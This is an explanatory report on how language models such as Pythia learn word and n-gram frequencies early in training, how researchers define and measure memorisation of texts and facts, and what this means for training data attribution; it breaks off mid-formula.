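# N-gram learning and the memorisation of individual facts over the course of language model training

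## How a language model is trained, and what counts as an n-gram, a fact and a memorised text

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each possible next word of a text. Large models learn to do this from hundreds of billions of words or more, and they seem to learn both general patterns and individual facts. The patterns include which words are common, which words tend to follow others, and how sentences are structured. An individual fact might be the birthplace of a minor painter whom only a handful of the training texts mention. According to a popular account, the model learns general patterns first and individual facts later.

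Whether models learn patterns before facts matters for training data attribution, which tries to identify the training texts that caused a given behaviour. A prediction based on a fact that two texts stated may be traceable to them, while one based on a pattern that millions of texts share may have no particular source. It would also help to know whether this difference determines which behaviours anyone can trace. The evidence on the order is mixed. For instance, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, found much word-for-word memorisation already under way very early in training. Part of the difficulty is that researchers use "memorisation" for at least four different things.

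### How training works

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, a model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Training raises the probability of the token that actually comes next, and it does so by reducing a quantity known as the cross-entropy loss. For a text of N tokens this is

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token after the tokens before it. A correct token with probability 1 adds nothing to the sum. One with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.61. A model that spread its bets evenly over 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8, which is roughly where an untrained model starts.

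The Pythia models are a convenient example because their training text, its order and many copies of each model saved during training are public. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released them in *Pythia* for the study of training, in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). They are small and old by present standards.

At each step of Pythia's training, the program takes a batch of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens each, or 2,097,152 tokens. It computes the loss on the batch and then the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. It then moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats this 143,000 times, for 299.9 billion tokens in total. A ten-token sentence that states a fact makes up about one part in 200,000 of its batch, so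 its contribution to the update is combined with those of about two million other tokens.

Each occurrence of a fact or passage in these batches is one exposure. Counting exposures takes some care because training can repeat the same text. Biderman and colleagues trained each model size twice, once on the Pile, a large public collection of English text, and once on a copy with near-duplicates removed. That copy holds 207 billion tokens, so training on it took about one and a half passes, and nearly half of its text appeared twice.

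The learning rate sets how far the parameters move at each step. For the one-billion-parameter Pythia model it peaks at 0.0003 and then declines along a cosine curve to a tenth of that. Other things being equal, then, a sentence that arrives in the last steps moves the parameters about a tenth as far as the same sentence would have done at the peak. (It also has less later text to overwrite it.)

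A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at a given training step. Pythia has 154 checkpoints for each model: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps. The early checkpoints are close enough together to catch quick changes. Later checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart, so comparing neighbouring ones can show that the model has learned a fact, but not which exposure caused it to do so. Researchers can look up the candidate exposures because every model size trained on the same data in the same order, and the contents of each batch can be recovered.

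### N-grams, worked by hand

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words or tokens, so a unigram has one, a bigram two and a trigram three. The term also refers to a very simple language model that predicts each word from only the n−1 words before it. The standard way to estimate this model's probabilities is to divide the number of times an n-gram occurs by the number of times its first n−1 words occur in sequence (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*).

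Suppose the whole training text is three sentences: "Ada was born in London. Ben was born in Paris. Ben lives in London." That is 14 words, leaving out punctuation. "London" occurs twice, so its unigram probability is 2/14. "In" occurs three times and is followed by "London" twice, so the bigram probability of "London" after "in" is 2/3. "Born in" occurs twice, followed once by each city, so the trigram probability of "London" after "born in" is 1/2. The table shows how the prediction changes as the context grows, and gives the loss on the last word of "Ben was born in Paris".

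| Words taken into account | P(London) | P(Paris) | Loss on "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (unigram) | 2/14 = 0.14 | 1/14 = 0.07 | 2.64 |
| "in" (bigram) | 2/3 = 0.67 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1.10 |
| "born in" (trigram) | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/2 = 0.50 | 0.69 |
| "Ben was born in" (5-gram) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The bigram model has correctly learned that "in" is usually followed by "London" in this small corpus, so it predicts the wrong birthplace for Ben. Getting it right requires a context that reaches back to his name. But most of the fall in loss comes before that point. A model's loss could fall from 2.64 to 0.69 without the model learning anything about Ben.

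Researchers can count very long sequences, and Jurafsky and Martin describe a system that handles n-grams of any length over 5 trillion tokens. But people keep writing new sentences, so most long contexts have never occurred before and have no counts to divide. A neural network such as Pythia keeps no table of counts, though researchers can build one from its training text and measure how closely the network's predictions match the table's at each checkpoint.

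The line between patterns and facts is also less clear than the table suggests. In a set of 9,332 sentences that people put to a restaurant information system in Berkeley, Jurafsky and Martin find that "chinese" follows "want" with probability 0.0065 and "english" with probability 0.0011. These bigram statistics are also small facts about what people in Berkeley like to eat. Likewise, learning the n-grams of English is enough to "know" which country's name begins "United States of". A fact that enough texts state in the same few words is an n-gram pattern, so the interesting cases for the "patterns first, facts later" account are facts that texts don't repeat in this way.

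### What it takes to recall a fact

In this report, a fact consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as Ben, place of birth and Paris. Fact recall means giving the right object for the subject and relation, in wording that need not match the training text. The 5-gram in the table completes "Ben was born in" perfectly but cannot answer "Where was Ben born?" *Language Models as Knowledge Bases* (2020) gives a real example of the same problem, in which a model that has memorised the sentence "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" may or may not be able to answer a question that is worded differently.

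A model that can reproduce a text may well be unable to answer questions about it. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) separates these two abilities and reports that the ability to answer questions is strongly linked to augmenting the training data with varied versions of the same knowledge. The paper also warns that a correct answer does not prove that the model extracted the fact from a text. If a model trained on internet text says where Abraham Lincoln was born, it may have drawn the answer from a biography, or it may have seen that exact question and its answer during training. Researchers cannot easily distinguish these cases by testing fact recall on ordinary internet data, which is one reason they so often invent people and train models on made-up biographies.

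### Four things that "memorised" can mean

The loosest use of the word covers any case where the model gives a high probability to the right continuation. This is easy to measure and says rather little about the text in question. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, give the example of "The murder was committed by", which a model may continue with "John Doe" simply because that is a common placeholder name. They set out the ambiguity with Bayes' rule. Writing p for the beginning of a text and s for its continuation,

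P(s | p) = P(s) × P(p | s) / P(p)

The left side can be large because s is common everywhere, which makes P(s) large, or because s is especially likely after this particular beginning, which makes the remaining ratio large. Only the second case looks like memorisation. To separate the two, Tiwari and colleagues divide the probability of the continuation after its own beginning by its average probability after beginnings drawn at random from the training data. In the largest Llama and OPT models they examined, between 55 and 90 per cent of the sequences that would count as memorised under an earlier measure failed this test. Around 40 per cent failed even in a benchmark whose sequences each occur only once in the training data.

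People also use "memorisation" to mean fact recall, which is difficult in a different way because the model must give the correct object even when the wording changes.

Verbatim memorisation depends only on wording. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) prompt Pythia with the first 32 tokens of a training sequence, generate the most probable token at each step, and compare the next 32 tokens with the original. If all 32 match, the passage is 32-extractable. They also record the share of tokens that match, but this share is a poor guide to whether the facts are right. In one of their made-up examples, the true text says that a patient is Jane Doe, who lives in the United States, while the model's version has John Doe in the United Kingdom. Seven tokens in ten match, although the name and the country are both wrong.

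The strict threshold also has weaknesses. The Pythia paper describes the choice of 32 as largely arbitrary, and a sequence fails the test if a single token is wrong. Eichin and colleagues could not confirm extractability for some 10 to 20 per cent of the sequences they drew from the published list for Pythia, probably because slight numerical differences between computing set-ups had changed occasional tokens. The measure also requires prompting the model with training text. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, found that three open models copied much less after ordinary sentences than after the beginnings of training documents. The longest stretch shared with the training data averaged 13 to 18 tokens after ordinary sentences and 25 to 32 after the beginnings of training documents. With no prompt, the models copied about as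 much as they did from training beginnings, or more, in three of four pairings of model and corpus, but most of the copied text was licences, code and templates.

Passages can become 32-extractable in different ways. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) sorts them into three categories. Recitation covers texts with at least six duplicates in the training data, such as Bible verses and software licences, and accounts for most of the extractable passages. Reconstruction covers passages that follow a template, such as a run of increasing numbers. Recollection covers the rest and is closest to the idea of remembering a rare text. It makes up 4.5 per cent of the extractable passages in the smallest Pythia model and 11.3 per cent in the largest.

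A model can reconstruct a passage that it never trained on. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected 50-token passages that a model could complete word for word, deleted every exact copy from the training data, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40 per cent of them. Near-copies and shorter overlapping pieces had survived the deletion, and some passages, such as counting sequences, were predictable anyway. When Liu and colleagues deleted partial matches as well, the figure fell to about 1 per cent. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the deletion experiment on OLMo-2-1B, which could also complete some of the passages, many of them licences and other boilerplate.

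### Feldman's definition, and the removal of one example

Deleting text and retraining leads to the last sense, counterfactual memorisation: how much better a model predicts a text because that text was in its training data. The formula comes from Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, who stated it for programs that attach labels to examples, such as "cat" to a photograph:

mem(A, S, i) = Pr( h(xᵢ) = yᵢ when h comes from training on S ) − Pr( h(xᵢ) = yᵢ when h comes from training on S without example i )

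Here A is the training procedure, S the dataset, xᵢ the i-th example, yᵢ its label and h the resulting model. The probabilities are taken over the randomness in training. Feldman would call a label memorised if the difference exceeds some fixed amount, such as 0.5. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, illustrate memorisation with a photograph of a cat labelled "chair". A model can learn to answer "chair" for that picture only by training on it.

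Feldman argued that good learners have to memorise in this sense because natural data has a long tail of rare kinds of example. If a dataset contains only one example of a kind, the rest of the data may not reveal its label. Birth dates are an especially clear case, since knowing about other people doesn't tell you when a particular person was born.

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted the definition to text by replacing accuracy on the label with the share of next tokens that the model predicts correctly. Comparing one model trained with a document to one trained without it was too noisy, because any two training runs differ by chance. So they trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents, and for every document compared the roughly 100 models that had trained on it with the roughly 300 that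 had not. In a collection of news articles, a 1937 notice in capital letters scored 0.65, while formulaic reports on new stock options, which differ in little more than the company and the price, scored about 0.04. Among articles with near-duplicates, the score fell as the number of duplicates rose (a correlation of −0.39), whereas verbatim copying increases with duplication. These were small models trained on their data 60 times over, so the sizes of the scores should not be assumed to apply to Pythia. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes the relation between this measure and other types of memorisation as unexplored.

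An invented example shows how much these senses can differ. Thousands of training texts contain the Lord's Prayer, and one parish history contains the sentence "Marta Lind was born in 1871". The trained model recites the prayer from its first 32 tokens, so the prayer is 32-extractable and its words have high probability. If the model is retrained without one copy, it still gives the right words a probability of 0.99, so the counterfactual memorisation of that copy is zero. In the sentence about Lind, the model gives "1871" a probability of 0.6, but without the parish history it would have given 0.01, a difference of 0.59. The model may also answer correctly when asked for Lind's year of birth in other words, yet garble the surrounding page, which then fails the 32-token test. If the probability had risen only from 0.01 to 0.05, the model would still give the wrong year, and a measure based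 on correct answers would show no change. A measure based on log probability, which Tiwari and colleagues use in their own comparison, would show a fivefold gain.

Training data attribution applies the same comparison to anything else the model does. An example's contribution is the change in the model's behaviour when the model is retrained without it. Measuring this directly is impractical, because training the largest Pythia model once took 72,300 hours of processor time, according to Biderman and colleagues, and there are hundreds of millions of passages that could be removed. Most attribution methods, including influence functions, therefore estimate the effect of a removal without retraining.

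Zhang and colleagues measured such effects by training 400 small models. For most news articles outside the training data, each training document had close to zero influence. They attributed this to the model learning patterns that many documents share. A few articles had one or two strong sources. The strongest were almost identical to the article, and many of the weaker ones were reports of the same event.

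## Early training: predictions that follow word and n-gram frequencies

An untrained language model produces gibberish, and a barely trained one produces little besides common words. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained a small model and had it continue the words "This is" at successive checkpoints. Before training, the continuation began "469 gush liqueur Defense trophies". After 100 steps, it was a row of commas. After 1,000 steps, it began "a few of the first of the same of the world's", and after 10,000 steps, it was "a great way to make a difference in your life".

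They did the same with 100 other prompts and five training runs. At step 100, 99.8 per cent of the generated tokens were "the", a comma or a full stop. At step 1,000, 86.5 per cent of the continuations contained the phrase "of the first", and most of those contained it at least twice. The sampling settings favoured the most probable tokens, which exaggerated the repetition. The output at step 100 is roughly what a unigram table would produce, and the output at step 1,000 resembles that of a table of short n-grams. Researchers have tested whether this resemblance is real by comparing checkpoints' predictions with actual n-gram counts.

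### Towards the word frequencies and away again

Chang and Bergen (2021) made an early comparison of this kind in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*. They trained four networks on books and Wikipedia text: two LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, and two transformers, the design that Pythia uses. At about 200 points in training, they recorded the networks' average surprisal at each of 611 words from a checklist of young children's vocabulary. Surprisal is the loss on a single token in bits, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the network gave that token.

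The curves started near 14.9 bits, the surprisal of a random guess from the whole vocabulary. Many then moved toward the surprisal that the word's frequency alone would give, even where that was worse than guessing, as with "lollipop". This can happen with rare words. If a word makes up one token in a million, a model that predicts from frequency alone has a surprisal of log₂ 1,000,000, or 19.9 bits, at that word, which is 5 bits worse than a random guess. The model gets worse at the rare word because it is moving probability to words like "the", which improves its predictions far more often. Frequency alone explained 91 to 94 per cent of the variation in when the networks acquired the 611 words, compared with 1 per cent for children.

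Surprisal concerns only the word that actually came next. To compare whole predictions, Chang and Bergen used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a distribution Q is from a reference distribution P:

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(w) × log₂( P(w) / Q(w) )

The sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary, and the result is zero only if the two distributions are identical. With the unigram table as P and the network's prediction as Q, the average divergence fell early in training and then rose in all four networks.

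The divergence from the bigram table also fell in the early phase, but this is weak evidence of bigram learning by itself. A bigram table also reflects word frequencies, so a left-to-right model that had learned only those frequencies would already be within 3.86 bits of it on average. Stronger evidence is that the networks then kept getting closer to the bigram table while moving away from the unigram table. They moved away from the bigram table only later.

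Any good predictor of English will resemble a frequency table to some extent, because frequency is informative about the next word. Chang and Bergen argue that this cannot be the whole explanation, because the resemblance shrank as the networks' predictions improved. For a while, the networks relied on frequency more than good prediction requires. The transformers did this even with bigrams, although nothing in their design favoured the preceding token at the start of training. An LSTM might be expected to favour that token because it reads tokens in order.

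Chang and colleagues extended the comparison to 5-grams. They trained five models, each with 124 million parameters, on more than six passes through 5.1 billion tokens of web text. At 222 checkpoints per run, they measured the models' surprisals on a million tokens of text not used in training. The correlation between these and unigram surprisals peaked around step 1,000, after 33 million tokens. The correlations with 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-grams then peaked in that order. The five runs were most similar to one another almost exactly at the unigram peak, diverged slightly until they approached the 5-gram distribution, and then slowly converged again.

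Chang and colleagues also examined what predicts when and how well a model learns a single token in its context. They counted a token as acquired when its surprisal had fallen halfway from chance to the best value the model reached. The token's frequency explained 76 per cent of the variation in the time of acquisition, and its 5-gram probability added only 0.1 points. Frequency explained 27 per cent of the variation in surprisal at the end of training, and 5-gram probability added another 32 points. Frequency therefore largely accounted for when a model made most of its progress on a token, while local context mattered much more for the final surprisal than for the timing. Surprisal was also most likely to rise again later for tokens with a low 5-gram probability. Chang and colleagues describe the whole course as early n-gram learning followed by gradual refinement of the improbable n-grams.

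### Text with n-gram structure and nothing else

The evidence so far measures how closely two sets of predictions agree on ordinary text. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) instead used text generated from unigram and bigram counts in Pythia's training data, in sequences of 2,049 tokens. In a bigram sequence, each pair of neighbouring tokens is plausible, but the whole is nonsense. They measured the loss of each Pythia checkpoint on these sequences, and did the same with 3-grams and 4-grams counted in part of the data.

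The three-sentence corpus about Ada and Ben shows why this test is useful. A bigram model of that corpus will often generate "Ben was born in London". A network that has learned only bigram frequencies will predict this text as well as possible, while one that has learned where Ben was born will do worse because it gives "Paris" a higher probability.

Pythia's loss on the unigram and bigram sequences fell steeply to a low point between steps 64 and 256, with unigrams reaching theirs first, then rose until about step 1,000. The loss did not rise on 3-gram or 4-gram text, though it stalled on 3-grams at around the same time. The random seed made very little difference. Belrose and colleagues also lengthened the warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate climbs to its peak, to 14,300 steps for the two smallest models. This did not consistently change the shape of the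 loss curves, so the training schedule probably does not explain the pattern.

After step 1,000 the loss on unigram and bigram text fell again, and in the larger models it ended up lower than before. Belrose and colleagues think this came from in-context learning, in which a model picks up the regularities of the text in front of it, rather than from a return to predicting by overall word and bigram frequencies. In the 12-billion-parameter model, early checkpoints had the same loss at every position in a sequence, while later checkpoints had lower loss at later positions, which is a sign of in-context learning. On bigram text this pattern appeared some time after step 8,000. By then the model could apparently work out from a few hundred tokens what kind of meaningless text it was reading. Belrose and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is correlational. In smaller models the loss rose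 once more towards the end of training, and they speculate that more complex features had displaced the early n-gram knowledge because capacity was limited.

They also directly computed the divergence of Pythia's predictions from those of the unigram and bigram models. It fell and then rose, much as it had for the smaller networks from 2021.

### The same order in over 1,400 checkpoints

By 2024, then, there was good evidence for the order in a handful of transformers and two LSTMs. The largest comparison so far comes from Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They examined 1,418 checkpoints from three groups of models:

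- Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including nine extra runs at each of the five smallest sizes.
- Eight GPT-2 models with 117 or 345 million parameters, which had trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.
- 18 new models that they trained themselves on OpenWebText for 4,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens. Six were Pythia-style transformers, six used Mamba and six used RWKV. Mamba and RWKV are newer designs that, like LSTMs, carry a running summary of the text forward from token to token.

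The new models allow an unusually well-controlled comparison because, for each random seed, the three designs trained on the same sequences at the same steps.

The test words came from FineWeb, another large web collection. Michaelov and colleagues took sentences that appear in neither training corpus, chose one word at random from the fifth position onwards, and cut the sentence off there. They then removed any truncated sentence that appeared in a training corpus. Every word had to be a single token for all the models, and a sentence could have no capital letter after its first word. This left 77,999 words for the main analysis and 39,474 for checking it.

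Michaelov and colleagues calculated n-gram probabilities by counting whole words in each model's training corpus. For n-grams that never occur, they used a rule called Stupid Backoff, which drops the earliest word of the context, looks up the shorter n-gram, and multiplies its score by 0.4. In the Ada and Ben corpus, "lives in Paris" never occurs, so the trigram score of "Paris" after "lives in" is 0.4 times its score after "in" alone, or 0.4 × 1/3 ≈ 0.13. "London" scores 1 after "lives in". The scores add up to more than 1, so they are not strictly probabilities, but Michaelov and colleagues expect this to make little difference with training corpora as large as the ones they used.

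For each checkpoint, they then calculated the correlation between the model's log probabilities and the n-gram log probabilities across the test words. In every kind of model, the correlation peaked first for unigrams, then for bigrams, and so on up to 5-grams. As the correlation with longer n-grams rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell. From step 80 onwards, the predictions of the 18 new models correlated with one another at 0.93 or more at every step, even across designs. The cause of this order of peaks therefore can't be specific to transformers.

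Model size made more difference to how far the models moved away from unigram and bigram predictions. Larger models ended up less correlated with unigrams and bigrams than small ones, but the small models' correlation with longer n-grams came close to matching that of the larger models. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) reports that correlation with 5-grams also falls as models get larger, from 0.57 in the 70-million-parameter Pythia to 0.44 in the 2.8-billion-parameter one. Its 5-gram scores came from Wikipedia rather than Pythia's training data, which may explain the disagreement.

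The timing of the peaks is less certain. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) puts Pythia's bigram and trigram peaks at around step 1,000. This figure is rough because the neighbouring checkpoints in the 2025 analysis were at steps 512 and 2,000. The table lists it with the other dates.

| Models | What happens | Step | Tokens so far |
|---|---|---|---|
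| GPT-2 style, 124 million parameters (Chang and colleagues) | Correlation with unigrams peaks | about 1,000 | 33 million |
| Pythia (Belrose and colleagues) | Loss on unigram and bigram text reaches its early low | 64 to 256 | 134 to 537 million |
| Pythia (Michaelov and Levy) | Correlation with bigrams and trigrams peaks | about 1,000 | 2.1 billion |

Models go through the phases at different points in training, whether training is measured in steps or tokens. The models trained on OpenWebText went through them in fewer steps than Pythia did, although each of their steps covered only a quarter as many tokens. Larger Pythia models generally reached the phases earlier than smaller ones, but the smaller of the two GPT-2 models reached them before the larger. So the order of the phases seems dependable, but their timing in one training run is a poor guide to their timing in another.

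The two Pythia rows also conflict. At about step 1,000, Pythia's predictions for real sentences are closest to bigram predictions, but its loss on bigram text has risen to a local high. A model that only computed bigram probabilities should do very well on bigram text. Pythia is probably already using more of the context, which mostly agrees with the bigrams in real sentences but is misleading in text generated from bigrams. If so, the correlation at step 1,000 is high partly because several different ways of predicting English give similar results.

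### What frequency and meaning add to 5-grams

Michaelov and colleagues ran a second experiment to separate the effects of word frequency, 5-gram probability and meaning. A common word tends to have a high 5-gram probability too, so a correlation between a model's predictions and one of these measures could be due to the other. A model may also give a word a higher probability because it is related in meaning to the words before it, such as "pilot" after "airplane", even if the exact sequence is rare.

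As a measure of relatedness they used fastText, a published set of word vectors. Each word has a list of numbers, and words that occur in similar surroundings have similar lists. The similarity score s compares the vector of the test word with the average vector of the words before it. They then fitted a linear regression at every checkpoint:

log p(model) ≈ b₀ + b₁ × log p(unigram) + b₅ × log p(5-gram) + b₆ × s

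All the variables are rescaled to have the same spread, so their coefficients are comparable. The coefficient b₁ measures how much extra probability the model gives to a more common word when the 5-gram score and similarity are the same.

The coefficients went through three phases. In the first, b₁ rose sharply from about zero and the coefficient for similarity rose with it, while b₅ dipped slightly below zero. In the second, b₁ fell and b₅ climbed steeply. In the third, both stabilised. But b₁ never returned to zero, so even at the end of training the models gave common words more probability than their 5-gram scores would justify, though larger models did this less. The similarity coefficient also stayed positive throughout, so similarity has some connection with the predictions that word frequencies and 5-grams don't capture.

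Michaelov and colleagues used two sets of word vectors, one from Wikipedia and one from a general crawl of the web, and the choice between them affects how to interpret this result. Similarity scores from the web vectors correlated at 0.67 to 0.69 with plain word frequency, and they correlated most strongly with the models' predictions at about the same point in training as unigrams did. Much of the apparent effect of meaning was therefore probably an effect of frequency. The Wikipedia scores correlated with frequency at only about 0.35. Most of the difference between the two sets disappeared once the regression accounted for frequency and 5-grams.

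In the paper's regression, three simple quantities together explained a peak of between 86 and 98 per cent of the variance in the models' log probabilities, depending on the model. The peak came when the influence of frequency was greatest, and the share then dropped sharply. Apart from the first few dozen steps (up to step 128 in the smallest model), it never fell below half, even for the largest models. Much of a trained model's word-by-word behaviour is therefore still fairly predictable from counts and word similarity, though up to half of the variation is not.

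As a check, Michaelov and colleagues repeated the regressions with n-gram counts from a corpus the model had not trained on, using OpenWebText counts for models trained on the Pile and Pile counts for models trained on OpenWebText. The fit hardly changed, so for the average word in an ordinary sentence, the relevant statistics seem to be those of English web text in general. This limits the method's use for attribution, because one could barely tell from such an analysis which of the two corpora a model had trained on, let alone which document.

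Michaelov and colleagues suggest that any system that learns to predict the next word may have to pass through these phases. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for more research on training dynamics, raises the possibility that the underlying bias is towards whatever occurs disproportionately often, rather than towards simple patterns, which may just happen to be frequent.

### Matching the model's top prediction with a rule

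Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, reports how often an n-gram table would choose the same word as a language model, which a correlation across thousands of words does not show. His main model had 160 million parameters and was trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories by GPT-4. He also trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia.

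Nguyen's several hundred rules are more flexible than ordinary n-grams. Each rule takes up to seven preceding tokens and keeps each one, drops it, or replaces it with a wildcard that matches anything. The rule then looks up what followed the resulting pattern in the training data. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule might look for "the", any word, "dog", and so pool the evidence from "the tired dog", "the brown dog" and "the furry dog".

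For each token in new text, Nguyen compared the model's predicted distribution with that of every rule and picked the closest. That rule's top word matched the model's 79 per cent of the time on TinyStories and 68 per cent on Wikipedia. Picking the rule requires running the model first, so these figures do not mean that n-gram rules alone could reproduce two thirds or more of a model's choices. The table shows how much the figures depend on picking rules this way.

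| How the rule is chosen | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed method: the longest run of up to seven preceding tokens that occurs in the training data | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| Closest to the model's output, from unbroken runs of preceding tokens | 65.2% | 52.7% |
| Closest to the model's output, with dropped tokens allowed | 71.2% | 59.0% |
| Closest to the model's output, with dropped tokens and wildcards | 78.9% | 67.7% |

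A method fixed in advance matches the model 57 and 44 per cent of the time. The other 22 to 24 points come from having more rules and choosing among them in hindsight. Nguyen calls the rules a description, not an explanation. He points out that a large enough set of rules would succeed trivially. If each word in the vocabulary had a rule that predicted only that word, some rule would always agree with the model.

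He therefore also reports how much the whole distributions differ, measured as the share of probability that would have to move between words to make them equal. When he chose the rules by this measure, the closest rule on TinyStories differed from the model by 27 per cent on average, and the fixed method by 47 per cent. Trivial rules that predict a single word would do badly on this measure whenever the model spreads its probability over several words, so the improvement reflects some real structure. On Wikipedia the two figures were 39 and 60 per cent.

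Nguyen's training curves agree with the other studies. The distance between the model and rules using up to four tokens of context fell and later rose, while the distance to rules using six or seven tokens kept falling.

### From average words to rare facts

None of these results shows that a network looks up n-gram counts or computes anything equivalent to them. Chang and colleagues warn that a model can reach the same surprisal at two points in training by different means, say by going on frequency at first and on something more like reasoning later. Correlations with long n-grams are especially ambiguous because they contain the shorter ones. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) uses an identity that makes this explicit:

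log p(word | previous word) = log p(word) + PMI(word; previous word)

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two words occur together than their separate frequencies would suggest. In the Ada and Ben corpus, "London" has a probability of 1/7 overall and 2/3 after "in". In bits, the bigram log probability of −0.58 is the sum of −2.81 for the frequency of "London" and +2.22 for its association with "in". The predictions of a model that used only word frequencies would still correlate with bigram log probability, because that probability includes the frequency term. The same paper fitted simple predictors to the internal activity of two models to test which of these quantities could be recovered. Unigram log probability was the easiest to recover, and the association terms were much harder than the full bigram and trigram probabilities.

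Michaelov and colleagues note separate evidence that some transformers contain components that perform n-gram prediction. But even if models really did predict using only n-grams during the n-gram phase, it would not follow that they learn facts later.

Average loss over ordinary text barely changes when a model learns rare facts. Suppose 100 of a million test tokens complete such facts. A model that hasn't learned any of them might give the correct tokens a probability of 0.001 each, while one that has learned them all might give 0.9. Their average losses would differ by 0.0007 nats, whereas early training lowers the loss by several nats. Correlations computed over tens of thousands of words are insensitive to rare facts for the same reason.

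The test words of Michaelov and colleagues are even less suited to this purpose. They left out sentences with a second capital letter, which removes nearly all names of people and places, and so most questions about who was born where. They also required single-token words, which removes many rare terms. Finally, they left out every sentence that occurs in the training data. This is right for a study of general prediction, but it also removes anything a model could have memorised word for word. Their models could therefore have been memorising passages very early, as Eichin and colleagues found in Pythia, without any effect on these curves.

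Michaelov and colleagues find that scores on standard tests, including sets of science questions, mostly rise after the models have learned 5-grams. This fits the idea that models learn patterns first. However, a correct answer to a multiple-choice science question may draw on many training texts, and they leave open whether the n-gram phase is necessary for later learning or just happens earlier.

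Results for individual rare cases are less tidy than the averages. In the study by Chang and colleagues, 122 tokens were among both the least probable 5-grams and the earliest to be "acquired". Nearly nine in ten of these reached their best surprisal within the first 1,000 steps and then became much worse, and 96 per cent never improved on chance by more than 5 per cent. The half-way rule counted them as learned early because their surprisal improved so little that they soon reached the half-way point. The object of a rare fact is often a similarly improbable continuation, so a date of acquisition taken from this kind of curve could be badly wrong for it.

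Nguyen compared a model's predictions for seven-token contexts according to how often each context occurs in TinyStories. For frequent contexts, the predictions were reliably close to the continuations in the training data. For contexts that occur only once, the probability that the model gave to the one recorded continuation ranged from almost zero to almost one. Nguyen also trained a model that could see only one token of context, so it had only the bigram table to learn, and it still learned the entries for rare tokens poorly.

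The statistics of the text may help predict when a model learns a particular fact. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, reports that corpus statistics predict the learning of facts that were not used to fit the prediction. In an experiment with a synthetic language, models early in training took more than four times as long to learn a fact when the same information lay in what Picozzi calls "deeper statistical evidence".

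## Why frequent patterns are learned before rare facts

The loss is an average over tokens, so a pattern counts in proportion to how often it occurs. If a bigram such as "in the" made up one token in a thousand, it would occur about 2,100 times in each of Pythia's batches of 2,097,152 tokens. A fact that the training data states only once, and whose object is a single token, would appear in one of the 143,000 training steps.

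Suppose also that the model initially gives the right token a probability of 0.01 in both cases, and that learning raises this to 0.5. The loss on that token then falls by ln 50, or 3.9 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms).

| | Bigram | Fact |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrences | about 2,100 in every batch | 1 in one batch, 0 in the rest |
| Fall in the average loss on a batch that contains it | 0.0039 | 0.0000019 |
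| Fall in the average loss over all the training text | 0.0039 | 0.000000000013 |

Learning the bigram reduces the loss 2,100 times as much as learning the fact does, even in the one batch where the fact occurs, and 300 million times as much over all of training.

The bigram's gradient is also much more consistent. Each occurrence's gradient has a part shared by all occurrences of the bigram and a part specific to the surrounding sentence. If the sentence-specific parts are independent of one another, adding up 2,100 occurrences multiplies the shared part by 2,100 but the sentence-specific part by only about 46, the square root of 2,100. The next batch pushes the parameters in the same direction again, whereas the fact affects the update from only one batch.

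The actual updates differ in size from these figures because Pythia's optimiser, Adam, divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. This helps parameters that rarely receive a gradient, such as the embedding of a rare word, but most of a model's parameters receive gradients from other text in every batch.

### Frequency times error

If frequency were all that mattered, common bigrams would dominate training for ever. They don't, because the gradient also depends on how wrong the model still is. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, derive this for a single matrix that predicts the next token from the current one. The average push on the link from token z to token k is

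push = p(z) × ( p(k | z) − p̂(k | z) )

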